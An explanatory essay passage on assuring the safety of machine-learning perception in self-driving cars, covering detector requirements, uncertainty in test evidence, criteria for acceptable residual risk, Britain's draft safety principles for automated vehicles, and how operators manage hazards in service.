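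The developers train many candidate models, starting from a network that an autonomous truck had used. They keep the candidates that meet the performance and robustness requirements on internal test data, then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They record each decision and its reasons in a log.

People who did not develop the model then assemble a separate verification dataset. They add extra images showing the extremes of each condition, and others showing combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. To find where the model fails, engineers add artificial haze to the images until the score drops below 0.90. The chosen model scores above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

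If that isn't enough, the engineers can add data, change the design or ask the vehicle team to keep the car out of thicker fog. But an operational design domain limits fog by visibility in metres, so somebody must first work out what visibility a haze setting of 0.5 corresponds to. Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, which the haze test does not measure.

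Each stage contributes part of the final argument. The top claim is that the detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it. This rests on claims that the translated requirements are valid, that the data are adequate, that the developers trained and chose the model properly, and that the verification results support the top claim. Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to reasoning, evidence and assumptions.

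### Why ISO offers no recipe

ISO says it offers principles because uses vary, and the stop-sign example shows how. The 95% figure depends on one car's frame rate, brakes and decision software. A car with a reliable map of stop signs could use a weaker detector, but no map can show where pedestrians are. ISO also chose not to cover the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in ISO/PAS 8800.

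Hawkins's steps closely resemble AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) explains AMLAS through a safety case for an object detector and describes its use in cars, healthcare and aerospace. But *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that AMLAS gives only high-level guidance on requirements and does not prescribe how to specify them.

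The drawback of principles is that two companies can follow them faithfully and choose very different thresholds. An assessor then has to judge each argument on its merits, which takes time and expertise.

Standards bodies are trying to add detail. In February 2026, ISO marked the 2024 edition of ISO PAS 8800 for revision, but it remains the published edition. ISO abandoned two earlier revision projects and now plans a series of full International Standards, starting with a part on definitions and concepts. According to the German standards body DIN, work began in June 2026 on two supporting technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

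Chinese and US experts are jointly leading another international project to set measurable limits. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, quotes the Chinese researcher Li Bo as giving a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. Shahbeigi and colleagues use a limit of one failure per 100 million hours for a car leaving its safe area on a motorway. The limits may not conflict, because they probably cover different events, but a numerical standard will be of little use until it defines what counts as a failure.

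### How doubts change a test score

Engineers must decide how far to trust a test score. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use a formal method called Subjective Logic to combine test results with doubts about the evidence behind them. Suppose that a model must succeed at least 98% of the time, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. But when engineers check 1,000 of the labels, only 997 are correct, and the data supplier gives no evidence for its claim that the images are representative.

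Subjective Logic expresses an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1. Belief (b) is the weight of evidence for a claim, disbelief (d) is the weight against it, and uncertainty (u) is the part not committed either way. After r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For the test results, b is 0.99495, d is 0.00500 and u is 0.00005. For the labels, b is 0.99501.

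*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) gives the rule for discounting one opinion by another. If B is the belief in the labels, and b and d are the original belief and disbelief in the model, then the new belief in the model is B × b, the new disbelief is B × d, and the remainder is uncertainty. A wrong label therefore makes the test less informative but doesn't count as a failure by the model. The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

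A supplier's statement has no successes or failures to count, so somebody has to choose its numbers. If an assessor chooses a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, the final estimate is 98.76%:

| Evidence considered | Belief | Uncertainty | Estimated success rate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.9950 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test results and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
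| Test results, label check and supplier's statement | 0.9801 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The estimate is still above the 98% target, but the lower end of the interval is now below it. Engineers therefore can't claim with the usual confidence that the model meets its requirement, even though its test score looked comfortably above the target.

More testing would hardly help. With 400,000 tests and the same pass rate, the final estimate would still be about 98.76%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the supplier's statement. The engineers should spend their money checking whether the images represent the roads where the car will drive.

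The result also depends heavily on the assessor's belief in the supplier's statement, a number that nobody measured. If the assessor sets this belief at 0.95 instead of 0.99, with the rest as uncertainty, the estimate falls to 96.8%. That drop is about four times as large as the one caused by all 200 failed tests.

Herd and Burton applied the method to a network they had trained on German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or about 98%. With so few signs, the 95% interval ran from 95.6% to 99.1%. After they allowed for errors in the network's own confidence scores, the lower end fell to 94%, and they advise assuming no more than that. They also say researchers still need to test how well these intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the method is more useful for finding the weakest evidence in an argument than for measuring safety.

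### From images to crashes

A success rate per image, even an exact one, does not give a crash rate per kilometre. To get from one to the other, engineers need something like this:

crashes per km = (encounters per km) × (probability that the detector fails for long enough to matter) × (probability that such a failure leads to a crash)

The second factor depends on how the errors are grouped. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car records about 57 frames of a stop sign over the last 80 metres. One detector might miss about three of those frames, at random, for every sign. Another might detect 19 of 20 signs in every frame but never detect the twentieth, because a branch covers part of it. Both detectors meet the 95% requirement.

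The decision software can easily compensate for one detector's scattered misses. With the other detector, a car that meets one stop sign per kilometre will drive through one every 20 km. If one in 500 of those crossings ends in a collision, the car will crash once every 10,000 km. The score per image does not measure this difference between the detectors.

Engineers can address part of the problem by writing requirements for sequences of images. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) states a pedestrian-detection requirement this way. Shahbeigi and colleagues write similar requirements for a lane-keeping system on a US highway. Their perception system must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. If it stops detecting the lane markings, it may extrapolate from earlier frames for at most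 0.94 seconds.

But developers still want a rate per frame to train towards, and the conversion depends on whether errors are independent. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the detector may report no lane in up to 79.8% of frames and still almost never do so 94 times in a row. The figure matches a calculation with independent frames:

0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Consecutive frames look almost the same, however, so worn paint that defeats the detector in one frame will probably defeat it in the next.

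They allow for this in wrong detections by assuming that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each frame, which gives a limit of 2.7% errors. This model is flawed, because a probability that starts at 2.7% and grows at that rate passes 100% after about 75 frames, roughly halfway through the 143. Their final requirement of 88.9% accuracy also permits about four times as many errors as the limit, which they justify by other safeguards in the car and by validation results. Anyone can trace the requirement back to the hazard, which is an advance, but some of the steps depend on engineering judgement.

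They also recognise that some failures are not random. If the detector always fails on a certain kind of road surface, a low average failure rate offers no protection there, and developers have to find the failure and remove it.

The third factor, the probability of a crash, depends on where the error happens. Failing to detect a pedestrian could kill her if she is in the car's path but may do no harm if she is on the pavement. Detection scores usually count both errors equally. Engineers can weight errors by danger, but they need a record of driving to check the whole chain from image to crash.

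### Looking for reasons to disbelieve

Asking how a claim could be false revealed some of the problems above. Safety engineers call each possible answer a defeater. For the stop-sign detector, one defeater is that artificial haze may affect the network differently from real fog. Another is that the verification images may come from the same streets as the training images, which would make the test too easy. Engineers can answer a defeater with evidence, change the design or the claim, or record it as a remaining doubt.

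One proposed measure of confidence is the share of defeaters that engineers have eliminated. Herd and Burton warn that eliminating three out of five does not make a claim 60% likely to be true. The remaining two might be trivial, or either might be enough to invalidate the argument. The count also omits defeaters that nobody thought of.

Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Bloomfield, Rushby and others, makes the search for defeaters part of the method. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) describes its three perspectives. Engineers first make the positive case, keeping it as deductive as possible, so that the top claim must be true if the claims below it are. They then search for doubts and try to resolve them. Finally, they assess the risk from the doubts that remain.

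A deductive structure can expose a missing part of an argument. Herd and colleagues divide the claim about a construction-sign detector in two. The first claim is that the detector recognises the signs when the camera works properly and the weather is within limits. The second is that the car detects when those assumptions fail and switches the function off. The detector recognised 98% of the signs, but there was no evidence for the second claim, and confidence in the assumptions was limited. The lower end of the interval for the whole argument was therefore only 89.6%.

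Doubts can also change after release. Herd, Kelly and Heinemann describe an assurance case for a construction-cone detector that uses evidence from operation. Confidence rises slowly while the system stays within its safety limits and falls promptly when it exceeds one. The rule is deliberately more cautious than an exact statistical update. They demonstrated it in simulation, so it is unknown how well it would work with incomplete reports from real cars.

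### Safety cases as paperwork

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to prove a conclusion they have already reached. The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", treated the work as a paperwork exercise, and left about 40% of the hazards open.

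Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

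Learned components make this criticism more serious. The developers of the stop-sign detector chose the score, the threshold, the list of conditions and the winning model. Developers who want to pass can make many small choices in their own favour without falsifying anything. A long argument with hundreds of boxes may also make it harder for a reviewer to notice that nobody has tested the detector in real fog.

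Supporters of safety cases reply that the remedy is independent challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but turn them into shorter "risk cases" focused on dangers. In the stop-sign example, people other than the developers assemble the verification data. Defeaters also give reviewers a recognised way to record objections, which the developers have to answer in writing.

Formal independence does not guarantee a proper review. The Nimrod Review criticised QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, for approving work it had not properly checked. A reviewer needs access to the data, time to run new tests and the power to delay a release. Independent challenge is a sensible answer to confirmation bias, but Leveson's point about missing evidence still applies, because no good trials compare projects that used it with projects that did not.

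Experts also disagree about whether a convincing safety argument is possible at all for some components, such as those that detect obstacles with cameras (Burton and Herd, 2023, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*). A reviewer must therefore be free to conclude that more documentation cannot make a particular case acceptable.

### End-to-end driving models

These requirements all assume that the car has a detector whose output engineers can score. In an end-to-end driving model, a single network trained as a whole turns camera images into a path for the car. It may never produce a box labeled "stop sign". Engineers can still require the car to stop at stop signs, but they can't require the network to detect them in 95% of frames. If the car runs a stop sign, it is also harder to tell whether the network missed the sign or detected it and chose the wrong path.

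One proposal is to train the network to produce intermediate results as well as a driving plan. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movement, with all its parts trained together to improve the plan. Engineers can score each output, but a good score for tracking pedestrians doesn't prove that the plan accounts for every pedestrian tracked.

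Other developers have models explain their decisions in words. An explanation such as "slowing for the cyclist" can help engineers investigate a mistake, but it is another output of the network and may not describe what caused the car to slow.

A more conservative option is to keep a conventional system beside the learned one. In the driver-assistance system that Nvidia supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end model does most of the driving and a conventional program runs in parallel as a safeguard. Engineers can write detailed requirements for the safeguard, but it still has to perceive the road, so it has the same weakness as the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby examined.

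Developers can also set requirements for the behaviour of the whole car and test against those. Recorded drives are enough to test a detector, because its outputs do not affect the images, but they cannot fully test an end-to-end driving model. Once the model steers differently from the recorded car, the recording no longer matches what the car's cameras would capture. Wayve, a British developer, therefore builds generative models called GAIA that produce artificial driving video. As with any simulator, engineers need evidence that the generated scenes affect the driving model as real ones would.

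## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A safety case can end with an estimate of how many people a fleet will injure, but someone still has to decide whether that number is acceptable. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries a year in one city. A company proposes to replace them all with 10,000 robotaxis, which the company predicts in its safety case will cause 70. All 70 are residual risk.

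### Criteria from mines, railways and courts

British workplace law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The principle goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of a mine road fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

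Suppose a thermal camera costs £500 per robotaxi, or £5 million for the fleet, and would prevent ten serious injuries a year for five years. If preventing one such injury is worth £250,000, roughly the value that British transport economists use, the benefit is £12.5 million and the company must fit the camera. If the camera cost £20,000 per car, the total would be £200 million, 16 times the benefit, and the company could reasonably refuse. The law sets no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so cases between these two need judgement.

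ALARP applies no matter how safe the cars already are, and it is demanding for software. A fix costs about the same to develop for ten cars as for 10,000, so more fixes become worth their cost as the fleet grows. With a learned component, the company can always collect more data and retrain, and it has to show when doing so stops being worthwhile.

A company can also do everything practicable and still have a dangerous product. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore proposed upper and lower risk thresholds in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that members of the public should not have to tolerate an imposed risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, it would not usually ask for further measures.

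French railway engineers judge a new system against an existing one, using a criterion called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"). A new metro line, for example, must be at least as safe overall as a comparable line already in service. The result depends largely on which existing system is chosen. The robotaxis pass if they are compared with human drivers, since they cause 70 injuries to the drivers' 100. But if another company already ran robotaxis that caused only 40 injuries over the same distance, a regulator could compare the new fleet with those instead, and it would fail.

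Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, comes from German safety engineering and sets a fixed limit for each person. It starts from the death rate in the age group where that rate is lowest, children between about 5 and 15, traditionally put at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than 5% to this:

0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001

or one death per 100,000 people a year. The base figure is old. In Britain about 1 child in 10,000 of that age now dies each year, which would halve the limit.

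Even the traditional limit is lower than the current rate of road deaths. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year among 67 million people, or 2.4 per 100,000. If robotaxis did all the driving, they could cause no more than 670 deaths a year to meet the limit. But if they did 1% of the driving and were no safer than human drivers, they would cause about 16 deaths a year, and the average person's risk would be 40 times below the limit. A small fleet can therefore meet the MEM limit without being safer than human drivers, unless engineers calculate the risk for the people most exposed to it, such as those who live beside the depot.

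An ethics commission appointed by the German government brought the term "positive risk balance" into the debate on automated driving. In 2017 it concluded that authorities should license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human driving, which is close to GAMAB with human drivers as the comparison. But the same rule put the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, so the commission did not treat a positive balance as sufficient.

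The "careful and competent driver" standard comes from criminal law. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Courts apply this test to one person's conduct on one occasion. Regulators now want to apply it to whole fleets, and the UN regulation on automated driving uses the same benchmark. If careful and competent drivers would cause only 60 serious injuries in the imaginary city, a fleet that causes 70 would fail the test, even though it is much safer than the average driver. Nobody has measured how many serious injuries careful and competent drivers would cause in a real city.

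### When the total falls and pedestrians are worse off

The people injured by the robotaxis may not be the people whom human drivers would have injured. Suppose the totals break down like this:

| Seriously injured in a year | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Everyone else | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Total | 100 | 70 | −30% |

The overall balance of risk can be positive even though pedestrians are worse off. This could happen if self-driving cars almost never hit each other but were bad at detecting people on foot at night.

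A regulator would probably notice the benefit before the harm. Injury counts vary by chance, and the standard deviation of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. The fall from 100 to 70 is 30/√170, or 2.3 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The rise in pedestrian injuries from 20 to 30 is only 10/√50, or 1.4 standard deviations, and chance produces differences of that size quite often. After five years at the same rates, the pedestrian counts would be 100 and 150, a difference of 3.2 standard deviations, but by then 50 more pedestrians would have been seriously injured than under human drivers.

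A rate per mile can also mislead because it leaves out changes in how much people travel. Suppose the robotaxis cause 30% fewer injuries per mile but are so cheap that people give up the bus, and total mileage in the city rises by half. Injuries then rise from 100 to 0.7 × 150 = 105, even though each car is safer than the driver it replaced.

### Objections to imposing the risk

The 30 pedestrians can object that they are being harmed to make other people safer. In real fleets, the harm could fall on narrower groups. When the British government asked for evidence on the safety of automated vehicles in 2025, respondents questioned whether the cars would properly identify wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, and children, who are low to the ground. Some also feared that perception systems would share the known failures of facial recognition on non-white faces.

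Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the risk. The same is true of ordinary traffic, which people have put up with for a century. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people may fairly expose each other to risks of a similar kind and size, as drivers on the same road do. A person who walks everywhere doesn't put a robotaxi company in comparable danger, and the company earns money while exposing that person to risk. But the same person is in much the same position towards human drivers, so this is partly an objection to cars in general.

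The objection about blame is harder to answer with statistics. Suppose a robotaxi hits someone on a crossing in clear daylight. A careful driver would have stopped, and the fleet's good average is little comfort to the victim. Human drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones also cause blameworthy injuries, and the fleet may well reduce the number of such injuries. But a court would not excuse a drunk driver because drivers in general had improved. A fleet can also repeat its mistakes. Respondents told the British government that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations.

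The usual reply is that caution also leads to deaths. An MP argues in Westminster Brief that 30,000 people are killed or seriously injured on UK roads each year, and that a self-driving car is never drunk or distracted. If automated cars did 5% of the driving and caused 30% fewer of these casualties than human drivers would, each year of delay would mean 450 more deaths and serious injuries (30,000 × 0.05 × 0.3). In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND found that, in nearly all the futures they modelled, allowing automated cars onto the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

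This reply depends on the cars being safer where they will drive, which a new operator has yet to show. It also fails for the pedestrians in the table, because each year of delay would prevent ten serious injuries among them.

Limits for subgroups would address their complaint more directly. A regulator could require that serious injuries to pedestrians stay at or below 20, whatever happens to the total. The company might comply by making its cars drive more slowly near crossings. But separate limits for cyclists, motorcyclists, horse riders and wheelchair users would each rest on fewer cases, so it would take years of crash data to confirm that some of them were being met. Engineers would have to rely partly on tests of how well the car detects each group.

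Regulators can also require specific behaviour, such as always stopping for a visible person on a crossing. Such requirements address the objection about blame, because a company that breaches one cannot defend itself by citing its average safety record. Neither measure obtains pedestrians' consent, and the nearest substitute is a public decision by people they can vote out of office.

### The options in Britain

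Britain is now making such a decision. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without them. In the imaginary city where mileage rose by half, automated vehicles could be as safe as those drivers and still fail to improve road safety.

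The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper dated 17 June, sets out the draft statement and the reasoning behind it. The transport secretary will use the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and in a yearly assessment of the whole fleet.

The choice of standard goes back to a joint review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that advise on legal reform. They considered three options:

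- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The imaginary fleet passes the average-driver test, with 70 injuries against 100. It would fail the faultless-driver test if the cars were to blame for even a modest share of the 70. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In 2022 the Law Commissions recommended that ministers set the standard.

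The government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver as the safety standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Its successor asked for evidence again in 2025. The Department for Transport (2026) summarises the 80 responses. Some respondents thought the standard too low. They argued that it implied accepting the current number of deaths, that machines can do better than people, and that the public will expect them to. Suggestions included making the cars ten times safer than human drivers, and requiring them to perceive and respond to a hazard in less than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a human driver. Others thought the standard realistic and feared that a higher one would raise costs, slow deployment and send investment elsewhere.

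The department chose matching careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard. It argued that this is already higher than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that a higher standard would depart from international rules and delay the benefits. It also said that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent. That is a weak reason, because the department concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either.

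However, the department cites research by DG Cities, which found that a level of safety above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. In the department's own workshops, support for the standard was moderate, and it grew when participants understood that the standard was higher than that of the average driver. Participants often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

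### Behaviours instead of a number

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, which some respondents wanted. No self-driving fleet operates at scale in Great Britain, and trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Risk also varies between types of road, and police records miss some collisions and have been unreliable in some regions. Above all, the transport secretary has to decide before the cars have driven, when their crash rate is still unknown.

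The draft therefore has ten principles, most of them about how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and act predictably. It should interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk, and with the emergency services. It should operate only within its design limits, and its design should suit the territory where it drives. The remaining principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all.

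An examiner can observe a car's behaviour before it goes into service. The vehicle authorities have turned the framework used by British driving examiners into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially for judging applications to run pilots. Ministers can also apply a standard based on behaviour to a single collision, where a percentage would not help.

But the department goes further and reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. This reasoning works for people partly because someone who drives well for 40 minutes in front of an examiner probably recognises pedestrians in nearly any clothing. A learned detector may pass the same test and still miss people in front of striped shutters. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence about a network than about a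 person, and the department offers no method for making up the difference.

The case against a numerical safety standard is convincing for the decision to authorise a car, but less convincing for the years afterwards, when the Act requires annual monitoring anyway. Ministers could authorise a car based on how it behaves and also announce the rate of serious injuries at which they would reconsider that decision. The draft includes no such rate and no safety outcomes beyond the Act's two aims.

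### What the draft leaves undefined

The central phrase has no definition. The draft comes closest to defining it in its principle on territory, under which comparisons should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This describes the drivers but not how safe they are, and official mileage figures do not separate them from other drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, namely someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

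Internationally, Britain has proposed letting manufacturers define much of the standard themselves. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a UK proposal of 31 May would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, either by modelling a reference driver or by assessing behaviour. Two manufacturers could then meet the same written standard with cars that differ in safety.

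The protection for subgroups is also vague. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The department explains that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but under the draft principle, vehicles need only avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Suppose the number of injured pedestrians rose from 20 to 30 while injuries among everyone else fell by 40. That would be unacceptable under the department's explanation, but a company could argue that the increase was proportionate and therefore met the draft principle. The department could remove this ambiguity by deleting "disproportionate".

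### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, as the law firm CMS notes. ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) the next day. It called the draft a strong and sensible foundation but, like the draft's sceptics, wanted more precision, asking for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

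MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators would monitor vehicles on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft rules set no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate them. This matters for acceptance because a car that drives carefully and competently may stop doing so if someone refits its camera at a slightly wrong angle.

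The principles were still a draft at that point. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. The statement cannot take effect without Parliament's approval, and the department expects the wider regulatory framework in the second half of that year.

### Who signs for the risk and who bears it

Several parties will share responsibility for a British robotaxi service. The company responsible for how the vehicle drives submits the evidence and must keep the vehicle up to standard. Technical regulators approve the vehicle type. The transport secretary authorises it to drive itself, under principles that Parliament has approved. If something goes wrong, the company may lose money or its authorisation, and the transport secretary may lose office. Insurers may have to pay, and according to a statement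 on the UK Parliament website, they will need time-stamped vehicle data to establish whether the automated system was driving.

None of them takes on the physical risk by signing. Passengers bear some of it, and so do people who walk and cycle on the same streets, who have little influence on the decision. The 65 organisations that sent evidence in 2025 included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers. None identified itself as a disability group, although many respondents worried about how the cars would affect disabled people.

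Local control is also disputed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examines who decides whether driverless passenger vehicles may use the capital's roads. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, welcomes the report's call for more local democratic accountability and objects that central government, not Transport for London, sets the timetable. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, but his objection does not depend on that scepticism, because Londoners will meet these vehicles daily while most of the MPs who approve the principles represent other places. The Act does give local authorities some power, since a service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

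The company needs to sign off on the residual risk, because only the company knows the system well enough to describe that risk. But its approval shouldn't be enough on its own, because the company benefits if the system is approved and its staff mostly do not bear the consequences.

### A record of the decision

Whoever accepts the risk should leave a record that others can check. Otherwise an unresolved hazard can pass for an accepted one, as the hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case did. For the imaginary fleet, a record might look like this:

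| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk | 70 serious injuries a year, 30 of them to pedestrians, against 100 and 20 with human drivers |
| Its uncertainty | The total could be between 50 and 95; little evidence on pedestrians at night in rain |
| The reason for accepting it | 30 fewer serious injuries overall; thermal cameras, due within six months, should bring injuries to pedestrians down to 20 |
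| The signatories | The company's named head of safety, for the evidence; the minister, for the public decision |
| The expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the company makes a major software change or enters a new district |
| The conditions for withdrawal | Cameras not fitted on time; ten or more seriously injured pedestrians in three months; any collision with a clearly visible person on a crossing |

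Pedestrians can see from the record that the signatories knew about the extra ten injuries, and can challenge the reason they gave. They might argue that the company should fit the cameras before it starts, and under ALARP they would have a good case if fitting them later saves the company little.

An expiry date matters because both the car and the human drivers it is compared with can change. The British government wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035. If human drivers in the imaginary city improved that much, they would cause 35 serious injuries a year, and a fleet that still caused 70 would be twice as dangerous as human drivers. Britain already applies expiry dates to permits for automated passenger services, under rules in force since 15 May 2026. An expert at the University of Warwick, commenting on the rules, welcomes permits that start short and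 lengthen as confidence grows, and that the authorities can vary, suspend or withdraw on safety grounds.

The conditions for withdrawing a fleet need to be set before anyone has a fleet to defend. Nolte and colleagues expect a good safety culture to allow for grounding the whole fleet in severe cases. But a numerical trigger can be slow to detect a higher injury rate. If the trigger is ten or more injured pedestrians in a quarter and the true rate is 20 a year, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about 3% of quarters, or once in eight years. If the true rate is 30 a year, the trigger still has only a 22% chance of going off in any quarter, so on average it takes more than a year. A lower threshold would go off sooner but raise more false alarms. The record therefore also includes a condition that a single collision can meet.

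## What must the organisation do, and what happened where it failed?

A rule for withdrawing a fleet protects people only if somebody counts the injuries, notices when they reach the limit and has the authority to stop the cars. These tasks can look like management rather than evidence of safety. With a learned component they belong in the safety argument, because some hazards will still be unknown when the cars go into service. The harm from an unknown hazard depends on how long it lasts:

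expected injuries = (miles per day) × (injuries per mile) × (days until the company fixes the fault or stops the cars)

Suppose a fleet drives 600,000 miles a day, roughly what Waymo's did in spring 2026, and a software update introduces a fault that seriously injures someone every six million miles. The company can expect between five and six serious injuries if it takes eight weeks to find and remove the fault, but 0.4 if it takes four days. A safety case that describes only the software would miss this 14-fold difference, which depends on how quickly the company responds.

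### One hazard through the system

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of roles, processes and records an organisation uses to find risks, decide what to do about them and track them over a product's life. It should work as a loop. Suppose a test driver at a robotaxi company reports that the car was slow to detect a man standing in front of striped shutters. Someone enters the hazard in a register and names one person, such as the head of perception, as its owner. If a whole department owns the hazard, it can stay open for months while everyone assumes a colleague is dealing with it.

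The owner proposes to collect images of people near stripes and retrain the network. A reviewer who doesn't work for the owner then looks for gaps in the plan, and might ask why it covers shutters but not railings. At the release gate, people with the authority to refuse release compare the test results with targets they set beforehand. If they could choose the targets after seeing the results, almost any network would pass.

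Change control covers changes to a system that already works. After retraining the network, the engineers repeat all their tests. They should do the same after changes outside the software, such as a new camera supplier or fewer staff in the control room. The company can also release the new version to 5% of its cars first. Over two weeks, the imaginary fault above would then cause 0.07 injuries on average instead of 1.4. But the engineers would probably see no injury in that time and could miss the fault, so a small release is most useful for faults that cause frequent minor problems.

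Once the cars are in service, staff monitor them for such signs. If a car hits someone, staff have to save the recordings, inform the authorities and decide within hours whether the other cars could do the same thing. Somebody on duty must be able to restrict the fleet or take it off the road without the sales department's agreement. Staff add whatever they learn to the register and make someone responsible for it.

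### Warnings that come before a crash

Injuries are a poor warning of safety problems because they are rare and come too late for the people injured. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products first published in 2020, therefore calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the claim is that cars stay stopped for school buses with flashing lights, the indicator could be the share of those buses that the cars pass illegally. When the share crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to fix the car or revise the argument even if no car has hit anyone. Companies set their own thresholds under UL 4600, so they can choose ones that are too lenient.

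Suppose a fleet meets 2,500 stopped school buses in a school week and normally passes one in 10,000 illegally. A bad update raises this to one in 500, or five a week. If the company sets an alarm at three violations in a week, it will get a false alarm about once in 460 school weeks and have an 88% chance of detecting the bad update in its first week. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ends with a car hitting a child, a company that waits for a collision will take an average of 200 school weeks to discover the bad update.

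This works only if the company can count the violations. A car that fails to recognise a school bus will drive past it without logging a violation, so the count needs a source that doesn't depend on the car's own perception, such as cameras on the buses or people reviewing samples of video.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has described its own loop in more detail than most. In its 2023 safety case approach, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, it divided the sources of risk into three layers: the car's architecture, its behaviour on the road, and operations such as maintenance and remote assistance. It also treated safety as something that engineers build up during development, predict at release and keep checking in service. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, add the twelve criteria that Waymo applies at the release gate. They fall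 roughly into three groups:

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering groundwork | System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
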